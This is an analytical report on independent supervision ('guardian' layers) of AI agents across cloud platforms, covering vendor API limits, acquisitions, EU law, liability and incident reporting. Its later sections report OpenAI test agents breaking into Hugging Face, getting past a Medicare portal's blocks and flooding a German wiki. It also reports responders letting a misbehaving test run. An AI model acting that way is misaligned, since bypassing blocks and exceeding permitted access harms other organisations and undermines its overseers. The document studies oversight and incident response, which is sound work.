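Montenegro called Microsoft the most credible exception to his argument, but thought Entra was unlikely to govern Salesforce's agents on terms that suited Microsoft's competitors. By November, Microsoft was extending Entra identities to agents on Salesforce and ten other platforms, so those platforms have evidently allowed more than he expected. But his point about the value of registries to their owners still holds, because Microsoft keeps the combined records, which gives customers another reason to stay with it.

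Montenegro also concedes that regulation could overturn the whole prediction. In his account, OAuth and the sign-in standard SAML spread everywhere because compliance rules forced companies to adopt them. He expects financial regulators to act on agents first. Regulators can change a large vendor's terms. After a decision under EU competition law, SAP (2026), the German company whose software runs accounts and orders for many large firms, agreed to make its maintenance and support terms more flexible for customers worldwide for ten years. Those commitments cover maintenance of software that customers run themselves, so they don't help an outsider who needs access to SAP's data.

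Regulation could also create demand for products that keep tidy registries of agents but block very little. Montenegro points out that auditors can easily check how many agents a company has registered, but not whether each agent's permissions suit its job.

### Slack's new limits

A neutral guardian depends on each platform for data, a request limit high enough to keep up with events, a price it can afford and a contract that won't suddenly end. The developer terms that Slack (2022) used for several years allowed the messaging service to end a developer's access without cause or notice. They also barred developers from using Slack's interfaces to compete with it and capped its liability to them at $100.

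Salesforce, which owns Slack, replaced those terms on 29 May 2025 and cut how fast some outside software could read conversations. According to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), the cut applies to commercial products sold outside Slack's app store, the Marketplace. These products can now make one request a minute and receive 15 messages per request. Software that a customer builds for itself can still make at least 50 requests a minute and receive up to 1,000 messages per request.

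Suppose a guardian has to read a million old messages to learn what normal behaviour looks like. The two limits give very different results:

1,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 66,667 minutes, or about 46 days

1,000,000 ÷ (50 × 1,000) = 20 minutes

The slower guardian would also fall behind at any company whose employees and agents together write more than 15 messages a minute. Its supplier could avoid the limit by joining the Marketplace, which is free, but Slack reviews each product and can reject it. The supplier can't avoid the limit by giving every customer instructions for building the same app, because the new terms treat that as commercial distribution too.

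Storage may matter more than speed. Cyprus Mail's *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data according to reports* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that outside applications can no longer index, copy or store Slack data long term. The change affects Glean, which sells AI search across a company's documents and messages. According to the National Law Review, Glean told customers that it could now access their Slack data only "on a query-by-query basis" and that its results would depend on Slack's own search. A guardian under the same rule could look up one suspicious message but couldn't keep the history it needs to detect a pattern.

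Slack says it wants to stop unvetted products from extracting conversations in bulk. The danger is real, because a copy of a private channel remains after someone loses access to the channel. The change also hurt companies that compete with Salesforce in AI, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which motive mattered more.

Slack later softened the change. It had planned to apply the lower limits to existing installations in September 2025, but postponed this to March 2026 and eventually dropped it (Slack, 2025). In October 2025, Slack's *API Terms update* (2025) clarified that restrictions on one set of data interfaces applied only to third parties. Customers could now use those interfaces themselves, so Glean's customers had more freedom with their own data than Glean did.

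### SAP's gateway

SAP went further in a policy it published on 27 April 2026. In a presentation, SAP (2026) explains that autonomous agents may use its interfaces only through an architecture it has endorsed. Large-scale data extraction must also go through such an architecture. Gartner's *SAP's API Policy Update Threatens ERP Composability and Third-Party AI* (2026) told customers to reassess their plans immediately.

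Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a clause that bars customers from working around the policy with proxies, gateways, custom code or impersonation. This is the most awkward clause for a neutral layer, because a neutral checkpoint is a gateway. The insurer could presumably still place one between its agent and SAP's approved entrance, but not use it to replace that entrance.

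Forrester and ASUG (2026), the American group of SAP users, describe two routes by which outside agents can reach SAP's data. One is through Joule, SAP's own family of agents. If invoice-bot-2 needed a list of unpaid premiums, it would send a request over A2A to a Joule agent, which would query the accounts. The insurer's checkpoint could inspect the request and the reply but nothing in between. The other route is a gateway that offers selected SAP functions to agents over MCP, so Forrester overstates the restriction when it says that Joule is the only way in. SAP runs the gateway too, and can measure and limit the traffic through it.

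SAP denies that it is locking customers in. It says they may use any company's AI platform if the connection follows an endorsed design based on MCP or A2A, and that it will talk to the customer before restricting anything. Its policy supports Montenegro's argument better than the two rival specifications do, because SAP helps develop MCP and A2A and still controls who can use them to connect to its systems.

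The first technical block applied to ODP-RFC, an older interface that some customers used to copy data in bulk to other companies' systems. A security patch blocked that use from 9 June. Forrester gives the example of a manufacturer that would lose its feed of financial data from SAP to Microsoft on that date. But SAP lets customers suspend the block until 31 December 2026, and ASUG reports that a similar feed over another interface remains a valid alternative.

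SAP's reasons are partly technical. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, said that SAP has to slow down an interface when millions of calls arrive, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. Agents can produce that many. SAP also gives a commercial reason in a sponsored article, arguing that an outside agent takes in both the customer's data and SAP's model of how a business works, which the company has refined over five decades.

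The cost to outsiders was unclear when Forrester wrote in May. SAP had made A2A connections and its tools for building and running agents free until the end of 2026, but hadn't published prices for 2027. E3 Magazine reports that SAP's German-speaking user group was also asking for details of a planned fair-use model. A neutral supplier with a three-year contract at a fixed price would risk having to cover fees that SAP hadn't announced.

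### Who has bought the independents

Larger companies have been steadily buying agent-security firms. The table lists deals that Montenegro and the wiki report, plus one from Claw Times, a small news site.

| Company | Buyer | Date | Agents that the buyer itself sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | 2025 | Agents for security teams |
| Lakera | Check Point | 2025 | Few; mainly security products |
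| CyberArk | Palo Alto Networks | Completed February 2026 | Agents for security teams |
| StrongDM | Delinea | Completed March 2026 | Few; mainly access controls |
| SGNL | CrowdStrike | Agreed by June 2026 | Agents for security teams |
| Astrix | Cisco | 2026 | Agents for customer service, among others |

Palo Alto Networks paid about $25 billion for CyberArk, but that price is weak evidence of what a guardian start-up is worth, because CyberArk was already a large company that controlled access for staff and machines. Claw Times puts the price of Astrix at $400 million but gives no source, so that figure needs confirmation.

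None of these buyers competes with Microsoft or AWS as a general place to build and run agents, so a guardian that passes from a start-up to Palo Alto Networks remains independent of the insurer's agent platforms. A narrower conflict arises when the buyer sells agents of its own. CrowdStrike sells agents that investigate attacks, and a customer who also buys its guardian relies on CrowdStrike to supervise CrowdStrike's own agents. A new owner might also raise the price, stop supporting a rival's products, or sell the guardian only as part of a larger package.

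Some other companies are harder to classify as either security companies or platforms. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a review of 46 suppliers and product families, lists TruEra with Snowflake, Arize with Dynatrace, and CalypsoAI with F5. The three smaller firms began as independent specialists in testing, monitoring or protecting AI. Snowflake sells a data platform on which customers can build agents, so TruEra's tools now belong to a company whose agents they might be used to evaluate. The Market Guide lists ServiceNow among the security vendors, but ServiceNow also sells its own agents.

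Gartner said in August that it expected larger security companies to keep buying start-ups in this market. Litan told IT Brew that traditional security firms already building guardian agents were themselves ripe for acquisition. Some independents have enough money to avoid a sale, at least for a while. Saviynt, which manages identities for people and agents, raised $700 million in December 2025 at a valuation of about $3 billion.

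### The precedent of the cloud brokers

An earlier group of companies sold cloud access security brokers, which provided neutral supervision of many cloud services. A broker could, for example, stop an employee from uploading a customer list to a personal file-sharing account. Start-ups built most of the early brokers. Microsoft bought Adallom in 2015, Cisco bought CloudLock in 2016, and McAfee completed its purchase of Skyhigh Networks in January 2018. Netskope stayed independent, expanded into broader network security, and went public in September 2025.

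Cloud access security brokers outlasted most of the independent firms that sold them. Microsoft turned Adallom's product into its own broker, which supervises Microsoft's cloud services and can connect to those of Google and Salesforce. Many customers evidently accepted supervision from a company that also sold some of the supervised services. The market for neutral guardians could develop similarly, with one or two independent firms surviving and expanding into broader products, and most Microsoft customers finding Microsoft's own guardian good enough.

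Montenegro prefers to compare independent guardians to a later category of products, which check the security settings of many online applications at once. No application vendor would build a tool to check its competitors' settings, so specialists did. Larger security platforms have been absorbing that category too, and he warns that independent guardians may have only a short time to establish themselves.

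Guardians depend more than brokers did on permission from the platforms they monitor. A broker could intercept an employee's upload on the laptop or the office network, both of which the customer controlled, without permission from the file-sharing company. When an agent on AWS calls one on Salesforce, the call may never touch a machine that the insurer controls. Brokers also used the cloud services' own interfaces to inspect stored files, which required those services' permission, and only this approach carries over to guardians.

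The cloud services probably also had different motives. A decade ago, a young file-sharing company had reason to welcome a broker, because the broker reassured worried customers and made them more willing to buy the service. Today's agent platforms sell that reassurance themselves, so an outside guardian both helps them win customers and takes revenue from them.

### Microsoft as seller and supervisor

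In May 2026, a customer asked on a Microsoft event page (Microsoft, 2026) whether the company had a conflict of interest in monitoring its own agents, and whether an independent third party would be better for security audits. A Microsoft employee replied that "our customers (not Microsoft)" use the tools to monitor agents, and that companies already use Microsoft's security tools to monitor its office software.

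This answer is incomplete. The insurer runs the tools and can read their reports, but Microsoft decides which events its agents record and when to fix a flaw in the tools. If a defect in a Microsoft agent leaked customers' data, the insurer would be relying on Microsoft for most of the evidence. The comparison with office software shows only that customers tolerate this conflict of interest.

Microsoft's financial interests in AI go beyond its own agents. According to Under30CEO, a TechCrunch writer who called Microsoft's approach self-serving noted that the company invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, sells cloud services to OpenAI and builds its own models.

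Microsoft's best defence is its reach. At a security conference in spring 2026, Microsoft said its security business drew on more than 100 trillion signals a day and helped protect 1.6 million customers and one billion identities. It could also see more than 500,000 agents within the company, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft says ungoverned AI agents could become corporate double agents*. A supplier that large may detect a new attack on one customer and protect the rest within hours, whereas a start-up with 50 customers might never encounter it.

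Frontier warns, though, that a product can list AI systems throughout a company and still be able to stop only some of them. Microsoft's figures don't show how many actions it could block on AWS or Salesforce.

An outside audit might be a cheaper remedy than a neutral layer, and it needs much less access than continuous supervision. The insurer could let Microsoft supervise its Microsoft agents and pay an outside firm to plant test cases twice a year, then check which ones Microsoft blocked and which ones reached the log. This wouldn't help with agents on other platforms, but it would address the conflict of interest where it is strongest.

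### Five possible owners

| Owner | Access to the platforms | Incentive | Funding | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Whatever each platform's terms allow | Wins customers on any platform by treating all platforms alike | Investors at first, then subscriptions | May run out of money or change hands |
| Security company | The same terms, with more bargaining power and often software already on employees' machines | Sells more of its other products; may go easy on its own agents | Existing customers | Good, though it can merge or drop a product |
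| Cloud vendor | Complete on its own platform; by agreement elsewhere | Keeps customers on its platform | Its cloud and software business | Good, but support for outside agents could shrink |
| Open-source foundation | None; whoever runs the software needs access | Wide use, though platform vendors may be among its members | Members' fees and engineers | The code survives if a sponsor leaves, but needs people to maintain it |
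| Deploying company | Sometimes better than a supplier's, as on Slack | Avoids losses that it would bear itself | Its own budget | Lasts as long as it keeps the engineers |

The deploying company, here the insurer, has the best incentive because it pays when a leaked statement leads to a fine or a lawsuit. Building its own guardian can also improve the guardian's access. On Slack, a guardian built by the insurer could read messages thousands of times faster than an unlisted commercial one. It would gain much less on SAP, which lets customers write their own interfaces but forbids using them to get around its rules on agents and bulk extraction.

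Cost is the obvious obstacle. Three engineers at $150,000 a year would cost $450,000, more than the insurer's Agent 365 licences, and three people is a small team for a system that has to run day and night. A large bank could afford a bigger team, but a company with 200 employees would do better to keep its agents on one platform.

A foundation could reduce that cost by maintaining shared software, as OWASP and the Linux Foundation already do for parts of the problem. But it wouldn't run the checkpoint or provide support when it fails. A foundation's neutrality also doesn't extend to its members' products. SAP, for example, worked on MCP and A2A but still put its own gateway in front of its data.

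The insurer could own some parts of the layer and rent others. It could write its rules for agents in a portable format, keep its own registry and logs, and hold the keys that revoke an agent's access, because these parts change slowly and would be hard to rebuild. It could rent the parts that improve quickly, such as the model that judges suspicious emails, from a security company. If Microsoft or Salesforce bought that company, the insurer could replace the rented parts without rewriting its rules.

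Contracts can also offer some protection. Forrester advises SAP's customers not to sign deals of three years or more for outside agents that depend on SAP's data without a written exemption from SAP, and to put price caps in their renewals. The insurer could similarly ask its guardian supplier for the right to leave if the supplier changes owners, and to export its rules and logs in a format another product can read. It should also ask which checks would stop working if Salesforce cut off the supplier's access, because a contract with the supplier doesn't bind Salesforce.

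## Who may stop an agent that acts across organisations?

The insurer has the right to stop invoice-bot-2 on any cloud, because the agent works for the insurer. AWS or Salesforce may not give the insurer a way to stop it, but neither would dispute the decision. The insurer has no right to switch off the debt-collection firm's agent, even if that agent runs on the same AWS service and handles the same overdue accounts.

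The insurer's guardian can refuse requests from another firm's agent, cancel any credentials the insurer issued to it, and stop the insurer's own agent, invoice-bot-2, from answering it. Because the guardian controls only the insurer's side, it can't read the other agent's instructions, delete the customer records that agent already holds, or keep it from emailing those customers. If the insurer's engineers broke into the other firm's systems to stop the agent, they would probably be committing a crime, because computer-misuse laws generally make no exception for victims who retaliate.

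| Who | What they may do about the firm's agent | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | Refuse its requests; tell the firm to stop it, if their contract allows | Depends on the firm to obey |
| The debt-collection firm | Stop the agent, inspect it and delete its data | May not know that anything is wrong |
| The platform that hosts the agent | Suspend the firm's account under the terms of service | Knows little about the agent's purpose, and may stop other work too |
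| A court or regulator | Order any of the others to act | Often slow, and may lack jurisdiction abroad |

A contract can give the insurer some of the firm's authority. Under EU data protection law, a firm that handles personal data on the insurer's behalf has to follow the insurer's instructions, so it would have to stop when told. The contract could add a one-hour deadline and a phone number that somebody answers at night. If the firm has bought the debts and collects them for itself, it makes its own decisions about the data, and the insurer cannot stop it this way.

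The two companies could also automate the order. The insurer's guardian would send a signed request, and the firm's own guardian would verify the signature and pause the agent. The request should cover only work done for the insurer. Otherwise one client, or anyone who stole that client's key, could halt collections for all the other clients.

Organisations' rules may still conflict. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an organisation that bans exports of its data, a project rule that permits one export, and a regulatory rule that permits exports in response to a subpoena. Their policy language resolves the conflict by ranking the rules, which works because the organisation accepts the ranking. Two independent companies have no shared authority to rank their rules unless a contract or law establishes one.

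### Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts flagged the intrusion, and the company's logs held more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face cancelled the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. But it didn't know which model was behind the agents or who was running them, so it had no operator to contact. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published its account on 16 July.

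*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs OpenAI's side from a talk the company gave at a security conference. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI was affected. On 20 July, it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials that had turned up in an investigation of its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report gives the same order of events for 20 July in less detail.

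The two companies were therefore already in contact on 16 July, each with part of the evidence. Better contact details wouldn't have helped, because neither had anything that connected the actions at Hugging Face to the tests at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems by the time OpenAI made the connection. However, the agents had gone on attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July, and making the connection on 16 July might have stopped them three days sooner.

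Two functions of a guardian layer, detection and revocation, clearly helped Hugging Face. A registry of its own agents would have helped almost not at all, since the intruding agents weren't on it. Only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, and its system for monitoring models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used its investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

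An alert would also not have been enough without someone willing to act on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to a test in which agents were already misbehaving, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after its most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

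### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. It requested information from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

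Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare's systems, apparently did not notice the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government would investigate why its systems had failed to detect the breach. The portal evidently had some enforcement point, since it refused requests. An alert connecting those refusals to the later access might have exposed the agent.

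Here the operator had trouble reaching the victim. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its models' past behaviour. It emailed Services Australia 30 days later, on 10 September, at a mailbox researchers usually use to report vulnerabilities. The agency took another five days to inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity authority.

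Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* tells readers to report cyber-attacks through a form on the Directorate's website, not through the agency's own reporting channel. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. He also said that OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts before telling anyone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

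Live monitoring at OpenAI would have been the most useful guardian function, because the longest delay came before OpenAI knew anything was wrong. Kwon said an alarm now sounds when a model under test uses the internet in a way it shouldn't, and that this let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government of a newer breach within 48 hours. This is only one case, and the account of it comes from OpenAI itself.

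A neutral layer of the kind Gartner describes wouldn't have changed much in either incident. Hugging Face or Services Australia could have used one to guard only their own systems, and if OpenAI had owned one, someone would have had to switch it on for the tests.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These would include an agent that prices life or health insurance for individuals, but probably not Invoice-bot-2, which sends payment reminders. The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

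| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk; keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months |

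Kaptein and colleagues, writing in March, expected these duties to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the pricing agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

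None of the three articles requires oversight independent of the platform. Article 14 lets the provider build the oversight measures into the system, so an insurer could comply by using a stop button that Microsoft designed. The insurer's staff must have the authority to press the button, but they can be the same people who chose the agent. The articles apply to one system at a time and don't require anyone to combine that system's logs with those of an agent on another cloud. Article 26 covers only logs under the deployer's control, so an insurer may have few logs to preserve if the platform keeps them.

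A guardian agent couldn't satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act by itself, since the Act requires oversight by people. It could help those people by deciding which cases they should examine. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a person who approves one step may not know that earlier steps already broke a rule, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval point through a series of harmless-looking actions.

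Article 25 comes closest to supervision across organisations. If a provider builds a high-risk system with another company's tools or services, the two generally have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. An insurer that built its own pricing agent could use this to ask a supplier for better logs. But the right belongs to the provider, so a neutral supervisor would benefit only if the provider passed the access on.

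These duties probably wouldn't have covered the two incidents, even in Europe and under the original timetable. The Act exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market, and the agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests.

### Whether a law could open the platforms

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, could also make platforms more accessible to a neutral supervisor, though it is mainly meant to help customers change cloud providers. Customers can export the data that their use of a service generates, including metadata, but not the provider's trade secrets. Providers of software and development platforms must also offer free, open interfaces to support switching, and similar duties apply when a customer uses two services side by side.

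The insurer might use these rules to get its agents' logs from Salesforce into its own records, but the rules don't give anyone the right to delay a live call.

The Digital Markets Act imposes stricter duties on a few very large companies, known as gatekeepers, for services that the European Commission designates, including Windows. Microsoft must therefore let other companies' products work with the same Windows features that its own services use, subject to justified security limits. The maker of a rival guardian could argue that these include the features Defender uses to find and stop agents on laptops.

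Cloud services can also fall under the law, but the Commission's original designations included none. In November 2025 it opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft's Azure, aiming to finish within a year. A designated service would have to give business customers, and third parties they authorise, continuous, real-time access to the data generated by their use of the service. This access would greatly help monitoring, but it wouldn't include a right to block an agent's actions. The requirement also wouldn't apply to Salesforce, which isn't a gatekeeper.

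The United States has mostly relied on voluntary standards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation houses the AI Agent Standards Initiative. In June, Joshi and colleagues cited it as a sign that standards specific to agents were still being written. Whatever the initiative produces won't bind Microsoft or AWS unless a law, a regulator or a large customer requires them to follow it.

Montenegro expects financial regulators to move first, but they have so far held back. Joshi and colleagues report that three US banking regulators, including the Federal Reserve, issued guidance on model risk in April 2026 that excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote. The guidance still holds each bank responsible for governing what it leaves out.

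An advisory from the US security agencies CISA and NSA and their allies recommends checking policy at every call an agent makes, not only when it starts, and keeping a durable record of what the agent did and under whose authority. A neutral layer could do both, but so could a platform's own controls.

### What it costs to read everything

A guardian may have to read about customers' debts, illnesses and bereavements to judge invoice-bot-2's emails. EU data protection law allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and sets extra conditions for health data. Collecting data in case it turns out to be useful is unlikely to meet that requirement. The insurer would probably have to assess the risks formally before using the guardian, and sign a contract limiting what an outside supplier may do with the data. In some countries it may also need to consult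 employee representatives, because the guardian would read what staff write to their agents.

EU law is looser than the insurer's own rule that customer data may not leave the EU. Companies can send personal data abroad if the Commission considers the destination's protection adequate, as it does Switzerland's, or if they use approved contract terms or another permitted safeguard. Even if the data stays on a server in Frankfurt, US courts can in some cases order a US company that controls the server to hand over the data.

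An outside guardian could also expose other companies' secrets. The pump supplier's agent sends the manufacturer a price, which the manufacturer may have promised not to show to others. Passing the message through the guardian could break that promise, particularly if the guardian's vendor also works for a competing pump maker. EU law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the pump supplier has reason to object.

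The manufacturer could avoid some of these problems by running the guardian on its own machines and sending outsiders only verdicts. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with a model it hosted itself, so none of the stolen credentials left its systems. It had tried commercial models first, but their safety filters classified the attack data as an attempt to launch an attack and blocked the work. A guardian that depends on a model hosted by another company could fail in the same way, just when somebody most needs an analysis.

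A guardian's mistakes also raise the question of who pays. If a guardian wrongly blocks the agent that sends help to stranded motorists, a customer left on a motorway would claim against the insurer. The insurer would then try to recover the money under its contract with the guardian's supplier, but software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at roughly the fees paid. If the guardian misses a data leak, customers may be able to claim from both companies under data protection law, depending on which of them failed in its duties.

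New EU product liability rules apply to products put on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly cover software. They let individuals claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that the maker was careless. An injured motorist might use them against the guardian's supplier, but the insurer couldn't use them to recover its lost revenue.

The guardian's records can also count against the company that keeps them. If the log shows that the guardian flagged an email as a probable leak and nobody looked at it for three days, the customers' lawyers will want the log. The insurer should limit alerts to a number its staff can handle rather than record less.

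### Finding and reaching whoever runs an agent

If a company has no authority over another's agents, it at least needs to find out which company does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents, similar to the common protocols websites use for secure connections. Some of these systems would attribute an agent's actions to a person or company, and others would shape how agents deal with one another. The rest would detect harmful actions and repair the damage, through incident reports and ways to reverse what an agent did. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the complete system.

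Attribution would work best for honest agents. If the debt-collection firm's agent carried an identifier tied to the firm, the insurer could trace a strange request in seconds. The agents at Hugging Face used other people's credentials, so they probably would not have identified themselves accurately either. A website could block every visitor without an identifier, but a public statistics portal that did so would also block citizens.

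The July incident suggests another approach, which doesn't need the agent's cooperation. OpenAI identified its agents when credentials from its own investigation matched ones that Hugging Face had cancelled. A trusted body could organise this kind of matching as a routine service. Victims would submit coded fingerprints of the credentials an intruder had touched, and operators would search their logs for matches. This would work only if operators kept good logs and searched them promptly, so it would do little against criminals who run their own agents.

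Some laws already require **incident reporting**, but they fit these cases badly. Data breach laws mainly put the duty on the organisation that holds the data, which doesn't help when that organisation hasn't noticed the breach. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or major damage, to a public authority. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Opening a few files on a statistics portal would probably meet neither threshold, and neither law requires reporting to the victim.

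Until recently the developers had no agreed practice for reporting unintended behaviour either. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI hadn't disclosed this. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then promised a framework for such disclosures. In Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI concedes that the industry has no clear reporting standard.

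Australia may impose a reporting duty. On 10 November, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, citing Reuters, reports plans for compulsory reporting, a regulator that can impose heavy penalties, and a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a reporting duty, and conceded that notification is currently at their discretion. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty yet and only ask officials to consider deadlines.

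Suppose the law gave operators three days from discovery. OpenAI's email would have arrived 27 days earlier, but still 57 days after the breach:

54 + 3 = 57

A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, which could be expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents and is spending over $500,000 a day on computing to review past activity. A company with a few dozen agents would have far less activity to review, but could review it only if it had kept the logs.

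**A way to reach the operator** partly exists already. Registries of internet addresses list contacts for abuse complaints, and many websites publish an address for security reports. These listings are less useful when agents act through rented machines and other companies' services, because the listed contact is then an intermediary, though it may still be able to shut down the rented machine. A directory for agents would also have to let operators contact other organisations, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia showed, and somebody would have to read the messages.

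The operator also has to decide what an outsider's complaint can trigger. It could treat a verified report of serious harm the way OpenAI now treats its own most serious alerts, pausing the agent unless someone can show within 30 minutes that the report is false. But anyone able to file convincing reports could then interrupt a competitor's business or an agent that schedules ambulances. A more cautious policy would pause only the agent's dealings with the complainant and leave any wider stop to the operator or a court.
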